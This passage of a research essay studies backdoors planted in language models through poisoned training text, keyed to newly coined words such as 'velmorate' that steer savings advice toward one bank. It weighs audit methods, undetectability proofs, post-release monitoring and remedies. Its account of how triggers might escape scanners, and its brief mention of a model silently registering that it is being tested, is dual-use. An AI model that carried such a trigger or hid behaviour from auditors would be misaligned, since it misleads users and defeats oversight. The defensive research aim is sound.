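Product names avoid much of this uncertainty. A company can choose a name a year in advance, keep it secret and decide the day the public hears it. Customers then have little choice about using it, because they need the name to ask about a particular account, whereas they can say "switch" instead of "velmorate".

The research on slang offers only hints about such names. Wang and colleagues show that use of a term for a new game mode rose sharply when the mode came out and then levelled off. They also mention "ASOS", fans' abbreviation for the novel *A Storm of Swords*, as a term that spread after the book's publication, but this example is weaker because the book appeared in 2000 and Reddit opened in 2005. Zhu and Jurgens found sudden surges of new words that network structure couldn't explain, some of which coincided with game releases. Stewart and Eisenstein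 left names out of their comparison because outside events might have driven the names' growth. None of these studies measured what share of launched names catch on. An owner can choose when to release a name, but many products fail, so the owner can't control how many people will care about it.

An owner may also have little to gain from a planted response. If the bank launches an account called Velmorate, any good answer to a question about Velmorate will mention the bank. A planted response would have to do more than that, such as leave out the account's fees or claim that it pays more than rival accounts. A bank that learned a competitor's product name in advance would gain more, since it could try to make the model steer that competitor's customers away.

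The names of laws and public bodies are better still for a planter who wants many people to use the word. If a new law changes how governments tax savings, millions of people may have to deal with it, whether or not they like its name. But officials choose the name, often late, and a bill can fail or be renamed. A government insider might know the name early enough, but a data contractor or a stranger who posts documents on the web usually would not. Nobody can plan a word that arises from a sudden event, such as "Covid-19", which became familiar around the world within weeks.

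A planter could therefore count on an owned name appearing on schedule, but on wide use only if the product or institution already has a large public waiting for it. A promoted phrase may or may not catch on, and an invented everyday verb like "velmorate" is a poor choice unless a small group of users is enough. The weakness of owned names, compared with slang, is that other people know them in advance. Companies register trademarks and brief retailers, and parliaments publish draft bills. An auditor could test the model with any name that becomes public in this way before the model's release.

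## Can an audit before release find the response without the word?

An auditor can test names that are already public, but nobody announces an everyday word like "velmorate" in advance. Without the word, the auditor can try many invented words and hope that one sets off the response. An auditor who has the model's weights can also look for traces of the planter's work, either in the weights or in text the model has memorised.

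### How many guesses would it take?

Suppose a category trigger or an unfamiliarity trigger covers a share q of the new words that people will coin. If an auditor invents n words at random and tries each in a question about savings, then:

chance of at least one hit = 1 − (1 − q)^n

To have a 95 percent chance of finding a trigger that covers a fraction q of new words, an audit has to test about 3/q invented words. It needs 299 words if the trigger covers 1 percent of new words, but only five if the trigger covers half of them, as an unfamiliarity trigger might. If 299 words produce nothing suspicious, any trigger probably covers less than 1 percent of words like them.

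Most new words reuse familiar material, so an auditor's list of pure nonsense could miss a trigger that responds to compounds of existing words. The payload may also appear only some of the time. If it appears in half of the answers where it should, the auditor needs about 598 words instead of 299 to find the 1 percent trigger.

A reserved word is much harder to find, but people will only use a word they can say, which reduces the number of candidates. One simple set of pronounceable words is the eight-letter strings made of four consonant-vowel pairs. Each pair has 21 × 5 = 105 possibilities, so there are 105^4 such strings, or about 120 million. If a test takes 100 tokens and a million tokens cost $1 (an assumed price), testing every string once costs about $12,000. Adding another syllable multiplies the cost by 105.

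| Candidates | Number | Cost of one test each |
|---|---|---|
| Eight letters, alternating consonant and vowel | 120 million | $12,000 |
| Two-word phrases from 20,000 common words | 400 million | $40,000 |
| Nine letters with the same pattern as "velmorate" | 2.6 billion | $255,000 |
| Ten letters, alternating consonant and vowel | 12.8 billion | $1.3 million |
| All nine-letter strings | 5.4 trillion | $540 million |
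| Three-word phrases from 20,000 common words | 8 trillion | $800 million |

The smallest search would miss "velmorate" because the word has two consonants in a row. Searching every string with the same pattern of consonants and vowels would find it, but the auditor doesn't know the pattern and would have to search many others too. Finding a fixed phrase is feasible if it has two words, such as "quartz ledger", but not if it has three.

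These prices apply only if the auditor already knows to ask about savings. If the planted response might concern any of 1,000 subjects, such as insurance or medicines, every price rises a thousandfold, and the cheapest search costs $12 million. The wording of the question also matters, because a planted response may appear on only a small group of prompts, as it did with Hu and colleagues' rare string.

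False alarms are a smaller problem. If a clean model mentions the bank in 1 percent of its answers, 120 million tests would produce about 1.2 million false alarms, and asking five more questions about each flagged word would cost about $600. The search may also succeed without the exact word, since many backdoors respond to part of the trigger or to a close variant.

### Can a model propose likely coinages?

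A blind search uses nearly all its queries on strings that nobody will ever coin. A language model might suggest better candidates, and Kim and colleagues tested something close to this with their Korean benchmark. They gave models the parts of 839 real new words and asked for the finished words. They left out words that join their parts unchanged, and scored each model only on words that it had failed to define.

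OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol produced the exact word in 63.1 percent of cases. The average was 37.4 percent for the 13 proprietary models and 11.1 percent for the eight open-weight ones. Adding a description of the concept and a sentence with the word removed made little difference, raising GPT-5.6 sol's score to 64.5 percent.

This task is much easier than forecasting. A forecaster has to guess which idea will need a word, which parts people will choose and how they will combine them. The models in this test only had to combine the parts, which Kim and colleagues call "constrained reconstruction, not free invention". Most of the words were also in use before GPT-5.6 sol's training cutoff, so its training data may have included even the words it can't define.

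A second test gave the models no word parts. Four copies of the same model played members of an online community where a real word had emerged, and discussed the situation for twelve rounds. The GPT-5.6 sol group settled on a name every time, and a judge model counted that name as a match for the human coinage in 47.4 percent of cases. The average for proprietary models was 20.5 percent. Each model was tested on at most 25 cases, and the instructions still described the concept that needed a name.

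An auditor may find this test worth paying for even if its success rate is low, because testing 10,000 suggested words for moving savings would cost $1 at the assumed price. The list could expose a category trigger, or a reserved word made of familiar parts. It would probably not include "velmorate", because "velmor" has no meaning that would lead a model to suggest it.

### Can the model be made to repeat the poison?

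If the planter's documents contain the word, the model may have memorised some of them. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026 relies on this possibility and works in four steps.

First, the scanner gets the model to produce text from its training data. Chat models are trained on conversations in which special markers show where each turn begins. The scanner enters only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continues with a message like those in its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token, to get varied results. The 12 test models reproduced the poisoned examples more accurately and in greater variety than the clean ones.

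Next, the scanner groups similar outputs and collects strings that recur in at least a third of a group. It then cuts the strings from the largest group into short sequences of tokens and places each one in front of ordinary questions. Three changes suggest that a sequence contains a trigger. The model processes the sequence almost separately from the rest of the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its normal answer becomes unlikely. The scanner combines them in a score:

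score = average over questions of (γ × attention from the question to the sequence + δ × unpredictability of the output + ζ × log-likelihood of the normal answer)

The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part of the score counts, and a low score is suspicious. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring sequences clearly changes the model's answers.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed hateful sentence, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt contained a certain phrase. In one of those five, it found a working string that did not resemble the real trigger. When the scanner failed, either the trigger was missing from the recurring strings or its score was not in the top ten.

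This is the most promising method for a reserved word, because "velmorate" appears in the planter's documents and the scanner could print it months before the public sees it. But Bullwinkel and colleagues planted all their backdoors by fine-tuning on conversations. A few hundred web documents scattered through pretraining are a far smaller share of what the model learned, and they don't look like user messages, so prompting the model with the marker for a user's turn may not make it reproduce them. Microsoft also notes that the scanner needs the model's files and works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. Advice about savings varies with the question, so the trigger would make the output only slightly more predictable.

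With a category trigger, the recovered text might contain many questions about switching savings accounts, all answered with the same bank. With an unfamiliarity trigger, it might contain many different nonsense words. The scanner looks for one recurring string and could miss both patterns, though a person reading the outputs might notice them. But the auditor can't learn anything from memorised text about a word that was never in it. If other people coin "velmorate" after release and it happens to fit a category, the auditor can at best work out the category from the examples.

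Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, tried instead to train the model to output its own trigger. Without extra training, their two poisoned test models never produced any part of it. The team then trained both models on reversed examples, with the answer as input and the question as output. After this training, the best of 200 guesses overlapped with the real trigger by an average of only 2 percent in one model and 4 percent in the other.

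Reinforcement learning worked much better. The model proposed a trigger, and the team attached it to test requests and rewarded the model if the trigger was short and produced the feared behaviour. One model suddenly began to name its trigger, "SUDO", over the course of a few training steps.

This approach could also reveal a reserved word, but the reversed examples come from the poisoned training data, which an outside auditor rarely has. The auditor must also know the feared behaviour to define the reward. Recommendations of a certain bank would be hard to test for, because the model could earn the reward by proposing the bank's name as the trigger.

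### Searching for inputs that produce the behaviour

Hughes and colleagues designed ToxScreen for an auditor who has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has neither the training data nor a clean version of the model. Their collection covers six base models with 1 to 70 billion weights and four payloads: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, writing in a negative tone, and writing negatively about one person. They also trained a clean control model for every set-up.

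The simplest method they tried is a token look-up. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, and tested each candidate on about 150 prompts. That is 3.6 million answers per model, or about $360 at the price assumed above. Then they ranked the candidates by how often the payload appeared.

The planted trigger ranked first among the candidates in 14 of 28 combinations of model, payload and trigger, and in the top three in 17. It made one Llama model with 8 billion weights comply with 97 percent of harmful requests. But some of the first places are weak evidence. For example, in one model that labelled requests as safe or harmful, 97 percent of random tokens also produced the wrong label. In another model, 344 other candidates ranked above the trigger.

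Because the team had put the trigger in the list, the look-up shows how well an auditor could recognise a listed trigger, but not whether the auditor could have listed it. "Velmorate" is several tokens long, so it would never appear in a list of single tokens. If it has three, a full search would have to cover about 14 trillion combinations of the same 24,000 tokens. The look-up could catch a reserved word only if one of its tokens were enough to set off the response.

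Prompt optimisation avoids listing the candidates. A program starts with a short string and repeatedly replaces tokens, using the model's gradients to find replacements that make the feared behaviour more likely. In Hughes and colleagues' tests, this never recovered the planted trigger. It found other strings that made the model misbehave, because a model has many weaknesses that nobody planted. The problem would be worse in the bank example, because the easiest way to make any model recommend a bank is to mention that bank in the question. An optimiser would probably find the bank's name long before "velmorate".

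The team therefore looked for something that separates planted triggers from accidental ones. Their curvature method starts with an internal measure B of the feared behaviour, such as how strongly the model's hidden state points towards refusal. It then calculates how a small change to the input would alter the effect of the weights on B:

M = ∂²B / (∂weights ∂input)

The largest factor by which M can stretch an input change, written σ₁, measures how closely the input and the weights work together to produce a refusal. For each candidate c, the team compares this number with and without the candidate:

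ρ(c) = σ₁(with c) / σ₁(without c)

An accidental weakness tends to reduce refusals while leaving the connection between input and weights mostly intact, whereas a planted trigger tends to bypass the refusal mechanism, so ρ falls sharply. Hughes and colleagues kept only candidates with a ρ of at most 0.8, which removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. They report in their blog post that a scan with this method recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for prompt optimisation. But this method also ranks candidates from a list, so it can find the trigger only if someone has included that word.

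These methods work better for a category trigger, because the list can include every existing term for moving savings. Other politicians' names exposed the response planted on Biden's name in a similar way. For an unfamiliarity trigger, the list should contain invented words. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that misbehaves on many unrelated inputs is suspicious even if nobody finds the exact trigger.

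Ordinary tests sometimes revealed the poisoned models too. Their accuracy on a benchmark of truthful answers differed from the clean controls' by up to 10 points, while scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. An auditor would need a comparable clean model to notice this, and the team describes its fine-tuning as cruder than a realistic attack.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar published a method in November 2026 that doesn't run the suspect model. It requires the suspect model's base model and clean fine-tuned versions of that base. Five clean versions and a separate reference are enough.

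The auditor subtracts the reference model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the changes specific to the suspect's training. If that training taught the model to react to a certain token, the early layers that process the token should have changed in a way that affects it strongly. For every token k in the vocabulary, the method takes the token's usual internal representation x_k, measured in the base model, and multiplies it by the weight change ΔW:

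strength(k) = average size of ΔW × x_k over the matrices that read the token

This ranking is nearly useless by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean models, the strengths had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore asks how unusual each token's strength is compared with the clean models:

z(k) = (strength in the suspect − average strength among clean models) / standard deviation among clean models

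The method discards punctuation and fragments of fewer than three letters, then returns the token with the highest z in any scanned layer. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. In a comparison on three models, it found every trigger with the second formula and none with the first alone.

Khilar settled on the procedure for choosing tokens before running the final tests, which makes the results more convincing. The procedure returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. However, a planter who knows the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The largest model in the final tests had about 500 million weights, the only task was answering questions about capital cities, and one in eight training examples contained the trigger. Khilar also cites another detector that reads weights. That detector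 was perfect on models with 1.5 billion weights but not much better than chance on models with 7 billion.

The method could catch a reserved word, and recovering even one piece of the word would greatly narrow the search. If the method returned "vel", the auditor could try it with every ending made of three consonant-vowel pairs, including "morate". There are about 1.2 million such endings, and testing them all would cost about $116. But the pieces of "velmorate" also occur in many ordinary words, and the method is worst at recovering triggers made of common tokens.

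The auditor also needs a trustworthy base model, which is realistic when a publisher has altered a well-known open model, or when a contractor has poisoned only the post-training data and the developer still has the earlier snapshot. If the poison was in the pretraining text, the base model contains it too, and the subtraction may remove the evidence. If the trigger is a category of words that share a piece of spelling, the audit might find that piece. A trigger defined by meaning or unfamiliarity would probably not depend on any one token. Khilar did not test either kind of trigger.

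Another reason for caution about all these success rates is that researchers measured them mostly on backdoors they had planted themselves with typical settings. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three older detectors for text classifiers. The detectors had done well on a standard benchmark but often missed backdoors trained either more or less intensely than usual. Newer methods may have a similar weakness.

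### Does the auditor have to know what to fear?

In their blog post, Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is supposed to do. Models have many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, if a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. A search for every behaviour that depends on a phrase would therefore raise many false alarms. They add that a well-made backdoor gives an auditor nothing to notice until the trigger appears.

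Microsoft, by contrast, holds that detection is practical only if it assumes nothing about the trigger or the behaviour. Its scanner is good evidence against the claim that a backdoor leaves no trace, because the models reproduced poisoned examples before anyone had entered the trigger. Khilar also found triggers without knowing anything about the payload. Microsoft's scanner tests only strings that the model reproduces from memory, so it avoids many harmless behaviours, which may be why it raised no false alarms on the 13 clean models.

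But the scanner's last step still requires some of that knowledge. To decide whether a string changes the answers, Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code. Neither would work for the bank, because the planted answers are varied and sensible and contain no code. The auditor would have to think of checking for commercial bias and then find a way to measure it.

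Hughes and colleagues are right that someone has to decide what counts as a suspicious change, but this requires much less than knowing the payload. Specifying a broad kind of harm may be enough. For example, an auditor could count every company name in the answers with and without each candidate string, and look for any name that becomes unusually common, without suspecting a particular bank or even banks in general. Testing the scanner with a measure like this, on models that favour a company after a trigger, would help settle the disagreement.

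### Are some backdoors impossible to detect?

Better methods may not always help, because some backdoors are provably undetectable. Shafi Goldwasser and three co-authors proved this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). One of their constructions uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message and anyone can check the signature, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid one without the key. A planter can build this check into a model so that it misbehaves only on inputs with a valid signature. An auditor who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find the backdoor.

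Another construction hides a backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple models that learn from randomly generated features, and the planter tampers only with the random numbers. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends this work to language models and to networks in a form that conceals how they compute. It defines a backdoor as undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models made by the honest training procedure from models made by the planter's procedure. There are separate standards for algorithms that have only the models' outputs and algorithms that also have their full weights.

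These proofs concern planters who control more than the training data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that someone who can only supply poisoned examples cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. The argument is short. Suppose a planter has a rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and training on a set S of labelled examples makes the model follow it. Then anyone can use the trained model to recognise triggers:

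h(x) = 1 if the model trained on S gives the planted response to x, and 0 otherwise

The training procedure is a way to learn the rule from examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the planter used can run the same procedure and recover the rule about as accurately as the planter installed it. If the rule is too complicated for any efficient procedure to learn, poisoning can't install it either.

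Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the poisoned models distinguished new triggers from other lists with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85 to 93 percent. In the hard version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret multipliers. The poisoned models recognised most of the lists they had trained on, but on new lists neither they nor the defender's models did better than guessing.

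However, the defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights does not supply them. This makes the result almost useless to an auditor when the trigger is a reserved word, since every labelled trigger example would contain "velmorate". The result is more useful when the trigger is a category, because an auditor who had found enough members could train a model to recognise the rest, possibly including words not yet coined.

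In another experiment, Kaneko obtained labels by searching the poisoned model for likely triggers. This worked well when the trigger was one or two strings but often failed when it required nine or ten together. The search used the exact planted response as its target, which an auditor would not normally have. The theorem also does not cover training texts that a planter has optimised by computer, as Bouaziz and colleagues did.

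The two lines of work are compatible because they concern different kinds of attacker. Someone who posts ordinary documents online or labels examples for a developer can install only a rule that training can learn. An insider or a publisher of altered weights can edit the weights directly, and may be able to hide a backdoor from any feasible inspection. Khilar interprets the theory this way and sees the weight-reading results as support for Kaneko's argument.

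But even an insider can't make an everyday word as hard to guess as a cryptographic key. A common key length allows 2^128 possible keys, far too many for anyone to try. A new word has far fewer possibilities because people have to remember, spell and type it. For example, only about 2^27 eight-letter strings alternate consonants and vowels. If the word is one of them, an auditor who asked the right question could find it by trying them all, for about $12,000, even if an insider had hidden it perfectly in the weights.

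## How can testing continue as new words appear?

After release, the auditor no longer has to guess the word, because people are already using it. Once they start asking where they should "velmorate", the auditor can put the same question to the model for a fraction of a cent. It is harder to notice the word soon enough among thousands of others, and to decide whether a few mentions of the bank are evidence of a planted response.

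Testing could run in monthly rounds. The auditor collects words that have recently entered use, estimates when each first appeared, and ranks them by how many people use them and how much harm a biased answer could do. The auditor puts the top 200 or so into realistic questions and compares the model's answers with its answers about invented control words and with a clean model's answers. Any word whose answers stand out gets a second, larger test before a person investigates it.

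### Collecting the words

Linguists already run automatic monitors for new words. NeoCrawler searched English-language websites, and Néoveille did similar work in several languages. Both compared text with lists of known words and used rules to filter out errors. Experts still had to remove the remaining false candidates, according to *NeoN* (2025), a paper on a similar tool for Polish.

An auditor can't rely on NeoCrawler or Néoveille now. *From 124 Million Tokens to 1,021 Neologisms* (Rossini and van der Plas, 2026) reports that NeoCrawler shut down in 2020. Néoveille also seems to have ended, and *Observatorio Lazaro* (2026) reports that its site was unreachable. The monitor described in *Observatorio Lazaro* updates daily and other programs can query it, but it covers only foreign words borrowed by the Spanish press.

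NEOTRACE, which Kim and colleagues built for their Korean benchmark, replaces most of the expert work with software. It draws candidate words from 12.8 million documents and about 207,000 search snippets. Some candidates match one of 44 common patterns of Korean word formation, and others follow a phrase such as "the neologism X". The system also picks up strings missing from its vocabulary and unusual pairs of known words. A classifier ranks the resulting 3.9 million candidates by their resemblance to known neologisms, and NEOTRACE keeps the top 2,000.

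NEOTRACE accepted only 386 of those 2,000 candidates, or 19 percent, as new words. It first drops any candidate that was already established at the time, using a list of 1.7 million forms. A language model then reads dated examples of each remaining candidate and judges whether it was new when it first appeared. A model from another company rechecks the doubtful verdicts and a sample of the confident ones. A human annotator checked a sample of 200 accepted words and confirmed 95.5 percent of them, so this often-quoted precision applies to the accepted words, not to all 2,000 candidates.

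Kim and colleagues also replaced the Korean-specific parts with English ones and ran the system on Reddit comments and online news from 2019 onwards. It accepted 210 words from Reddit and 160 from the news. An auditor who wants 200 words a month needs far more, but can accept more false candidates than a dictionary-maker can. If an answer takes 500 tokens and a million tokens cost $1, 50 answers about a false candidate waste about 2.5 cents. Testing all 2,000 candidates would cost about $50, so it makes sense to skip most of the checking and accept a messier list.

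### What the monitors miss

Rossini and van der Plas give a rough measure of how many new words a monitor misses. Their system reduced 124.6 million distinct strings from Reddit to 1,021 candidates, of which 599 were real new words or names. They compared the results with a list of new words from dictionaries and similar sources. Of the 53 listed words that had actually appeared after 2015, the system found 20, or 38 percent.

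In 26 of the 33 misses, the string already existed with another meaning or use. "Rizz", for example, had been a character's name, and "simp" had been part of a gaming clan's name. "Velmorate" is fairly safe from this problem, although even a few old uses as a username could make a strict filter miss it.

These systems aren't designed to detect new meanings of familiar words. Rossini and van der Plas give the example of "Karen", an ordinary first name that became an insult. Kim and colleagues leave such cases out because new senses are hard to date, and Area and colleagues excluded them because their text collections did not distinguish between senses. For *NEO-BENCH*, Zheng and colleagues picked out 2,105 new words and phrases by hand from Reddit and news candidates, and 207 of them, about a tenth, were new meanings of existing words. An auditor could look for familiar words that suddenly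 appear alongside different words, such as "harvest" next to "interest rates", and have a person read the examples.

These systems are also worse at finding fixed phrases than single words. Rossini and van der Plas's system examines one word at a time, so it can't find "touch grass". It also discards anything that contains a digit. The English version of NEOTRACE looks for two-word phrases, but it found only 12 to 14 percent of the known multiword expressions, compared with 40 to 76 percent of the single words.

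Auditors need a separate list of names because NEOTRACE excludes proper names and the official names that institutions choose, although it accepts popular nicknames such as Korea's "yellow-envelope act". The exclusion is reasonable for a study of word formation, but auditors can collect the missing names from trademark registers, product announcements and draft laws.

Public text also leaves out much of the language people use. Area and colleagues point out that newspapers and similar sources barely record words that spread through speech and social networks. A word that people use mainly in private messages may reach a chatbot before any monitor finds it.

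Dating the words is less of a problem. NEOTRACE's estimates fall within a year of lexicographers' dates for 90 percent of the words that Kim and colleagues could check. This is too coarse to show whether a word that appeared close to a model's release came before or after it, but the auditor can test every doubtful word.

### Which words should come first?

At 200 words a month, an auditor would test 2,400 a year, a little over a quarter of the 8,500 that English gains by the estimate for printed books. A simple ranking would be:

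priority = expected number of questions containing the word × harm from one bad answer

When new words are ranked for testing, those about money, medicine, security and voting should get extra weight. A new name for a dance might attract 50 times as many questions as "velmorate" and still rank lower, because a biased answer about a dance wouldn't cost anyone their savings. Recent growth should count as well as current use, since a word can go from obscure to common within weeks.

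A planter who knows this ranking could target a small group of wealthy savers and stay below the cut-off. The auditor can make that riskier by filling perhaps 20 of the 200 places with words drawn at random from the rest of the list.

### Putting the words into questions

Before release, the auditor may not know which subject to ask about. Once people start using a new word such as "velmorate", the auditor can tell from their sentences that it concerns savings.

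The auditor can adapt those sentences into 50 varied questions, since a planted response may appear on only a few prompts. The auditor might ask what the word means, whether velmorating is worthwhile, or which bank to use. If the model can act as an agent, a few prompts should also include a task for it to carry out.

Auditors then ask the model the same 50 questions with "velmorate" replaced by matched control words and by ordinary verbs such as "move". They also ask a clean model the original "velmorate" questions. They first test without web search to see what comes from the weights, then repeat the tests with search to see what users receive.

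A passed test applies only to the version of the model tested. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the documents of companies that serve models and found notice periods for changes ranging from none to six months. Facchini recommends auditing again whenever the model changes, rather than on fixed dates. Auditors would then rerun the old list of words as well as add new ones. Repeating a year's list of 2,400 words would cost about $60 per model at the price assumed above, not counting the controls.

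### How many mentions of the bank are too many?

Suppose the favoured bank appears in 0.1 percent of the answers about control words. The auditor gets 50 answers about each new word and counts the hits, meaning answers that recommend the bank. If each answer has the same independent probability p of being a hit, then:

chance of three or more hits = 1 − (1 − p)^50 − 50p(1 − p)^49 − 1,225p²(1 − p)^48

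For a harmless word, p is 0.001, and the chance of a false alarm with a threshold of three hits is about 0.0019 percent. The threshold must be this strict because the auditor will test 2,400 words in a year. To keep the chance of any false alarm during the year below 5 percent, the chance for each word can be at most 0.05/2,400, or about 0.0021 percent. Three hits is the lowest threshold that meets this limit.

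| Hits needed to flag a word | Expected false alarms per year | Chance of catching a response that fires 5% of the time | Chance of catching one that fires 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 117 | 92% | over 99% |
| 2 or more | 2.8 | 72% | over 99% |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 46% | over 99% |

The test is therefore very good at finding strong responses but misses more than half of the weak ones. It also usually misses a response that is strong on only a few questions. If the bank appears in 20 percent of attempts for a tenth of the questions and never for the rest, the overall rate is 2 percent and the chance of catching it is about 8 percent.

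The auditor could collect another 200 answers for every word with at least one hit, and flag the word if at least four of the new answers recommend the bank. About 117 harmless words a year would go through this second round, adding roughly 20 percent to the total number of answers. The chance of catching a response that fires 5 percent of the time would double to about 91 percent, and the chance of a false alarm during the year would fall below 1 percent.

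The second round also matters because three hits are not enough evidence to accuse a bank. Suppose an auditor tests 100 models for a year with the simple three-hit rule, and only one has a planted response. The auditor should expect four or five false alarms alongside the one real find.

The test depends on the 0.1 percent control rate, which takes many answers to measure. Ten hits in 10,000 control answers would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.05 to 0.18 percent. If the true rate were 0.2 percent, the chance of a false alarm during the year would rise from under 5 percent to about 30 percent. A large, well-known bank would come up more often in ordinary answers. If its control rate were 1 percent, the auditor would need six hits to flag a word and would catch the weaker response only 4 percent of the time.

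The formula also assumes that all harmless words produce hits at the same rate, which is unlikely. A new word that resembles the bank's name, or sounds like one of its accounts, could produce many hits even in a clean model. More answers from the suspect model would only confirm that the word produces many hits, so the auditor has to compare those answers with a clean model's answers to the same questions.

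### What if nobody knows the payload?

So far, the auditor has been counting mentions of one bank. If the auditor doesn't suspect a particular company, they can count mentions of every company, as in an audit before release. With 1,000 companies, each with a control rate of 0.1 percent, a year's testing involves 2.4 million comparisons instead of 2,400.

This raises the threshold from three hits to five, but the test still has a 98 percent chance of catching a response that fires 20 percent of the time. For a response that fires 5 percent of the time, that chance drops from 46 to 10 percent. Testing ten times as many words has a smaller effect, raising the threshold for a single known bank to four hits.

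Many payloads contain no name to count. The model might leave out an account's fees or write slightly less secure code. Because a new word usually has an ordinary paraphrase, the auditor can test for these payloads by comparing answers to the two wordings. "Where should I velmorate my savings?" and "Where should I move my savings to get a better rate?" should receive much the same advice. A person or another model can read both sets of answers without knowing which is which and look for differences in what they recommend or omit. This method would miss a category trigger based on meaning, because the paraphrase would activate it too.

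Anyone who reads enough answers will find some odd pattern by chance. The auditor should therefore use one batch of answers to decide which pattern to count, and then count it in a fresh batch.

Access to the model's internal activity could help with this testing. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe hidden states in words and another to reconstruct those states from the descriptions. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, this method revealed cases in which the model internally represented a situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

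The team also gave the tool to automated auditors investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These auditors did better than others without the tool, and could succeed without seeing the model's training data. If the tool's description of the hidden state at "velmorate" mentioned a bank that nobody had named, the auditor would have an excellent lead. The auditor would still have to confirm it with ordinary tests, because the team trained the tool to reconstruct hidden states, not to give true explanations.

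### Watching the model in use

A developer can also look for planted responses in real conversations. It could compare how often each company appears in answers to questions that contain a new word and in answers to similar questions that don't. If the bank appears in 2 percent of ordinary answers about savings and 20 percent of those with "velmorate", 100 conversations containing the word would make the difference obvious. This method covers words that no public monitor has found, and it concentrates on the words that people use with the model. However, about 20 people would already have received the recommendation in those 100 conversations.

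Real conversations can also be misleading because, if the bank launched the word, people who use it may mention the bank themselves. The developer can check by rerunning the same questions with "move" in place of "velmorate". The main drawback is privacy, since people tell chatbots about their debts and illnesses. Storing only counts, and only for words that many different people have used, would reduce the risk but delay detection of rare words.

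User reports avoid most of this intrusion, because people choose what to send. They would work well if the payload were gibberish or a sudden switch to German. But users have no reason to report a sensible recommendation of a real bank, especially as each user sees only one answer. Reports are therefore more useful for finding new words to test than for detecting subtle commercial bias.

A filter could instead stop odd words before they reach the model. It would work immediately, without anyone knowing the payload, but it would flag a lot of harmless text. Of the 124.6 million distinct strings that Rossini and van der Plas extracted, about 91 percent were missing from their list of 16.3 million known words. Most were typos, joined words and other noise. The internal signal for unknown names that Ferrando and colleagues studied is more selective, but even in the smaller Gemma model it would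 flag about one token in 200.

The filter also needs a way to handle the words it flags. Blocking them would make the chatbot useless for anything new. A second model could rewrite the question in familiar words, but models often misunderstand new words, so the rewrite might change the meaning. Asking the user to explain the word is safer but would quickly become annoying. This kind of filter might suit a general chatbot less well than a system that approves payments, where an occasional extra question is acceptable.

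Monitors that read a model's internal activity are a newer option. Lindsey (2026) argues in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are becoming more important because checks on a model's output and written reasoning may catch less as models do more of their thinking internally. Anthropic already uses such tools in production, though Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team's priority is detecting misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. A planted preference for a bank may not look like deception inside the model, so a monitor would probably need to be trained or adapted to notice it.

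| Method | Coverage | Cost | Privacy | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled word tests | Public words on the list, mainly strong responses | Low | No user data | Up to a month or more |
| Screening real traffic | Any word that enough users type | Moderate, including secure storage | Most intrusive | Until enough people have received the response |
| User reports | Mostly obvious payloads | Low, plus staff time | Users choose what to share | Unpredictable |
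| Filter for odd words | Unfamiliar strings, but not new meanings of old words | Low to run, high in disruption | Automatic processing of every message | None |
| Internal-activity monitor | Whatever the monitor can recognise | High to develop, and it needs access to the model's internals | Automatic processing of every message | Little or none |

For most developers, it would be sensible to combine scheduled tests with limited traffic counts. The tests can find a strong response before many people encounter it, and the counts can supply words that the public monitors missed. Filters are more useful once someone has identified the word to block.

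### After a find

The auditor should first save the evidence, including the exact prompts, answers, settings and model version. The quickest remedy is then to keep the trigger from reaching the model.

Khilar tested this in a model with 360 million weights, identifying one token from each of six planted trigger phrases and deleting that token from every prompt. The average attack success rate fell from 100 percent to 5 percent, though the worst of the six triggers still worked 23 percent of the time. Accuracy on normal questions stayed at 88 percent. Editing the weights to suppress the same token was less effective, leaving an average success rate of 10 percent and a worst case of 59 percent. In a related test on 17 models, the average success rate was still 99 percent after further training on clean data, so a developer can't assume that ordinary retraining will remove the response.

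Deletion worked well partly because the trigger phrases were unrelated to the questions. If a filter deleted "velmorate" from "Where should I velmorate my savings?", the question would no longer make sense. The developer would have to substitute a phrase such as "move for a better rate", and do the same for "velmorating", "velmorated" and common misspellings. Each variant needs a new test. The substitute also needs one, because a category trigger based on meaning would survive the change.

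A filter also protects only the services that use it. Khilar notes that a weight edit's one advantage is that it travels with the model. That matters most for open weights, because their publisher can't make everyone who downloaded the model install a filter. The publisher can warn them and release a corrected version, but some will keep using the old one.

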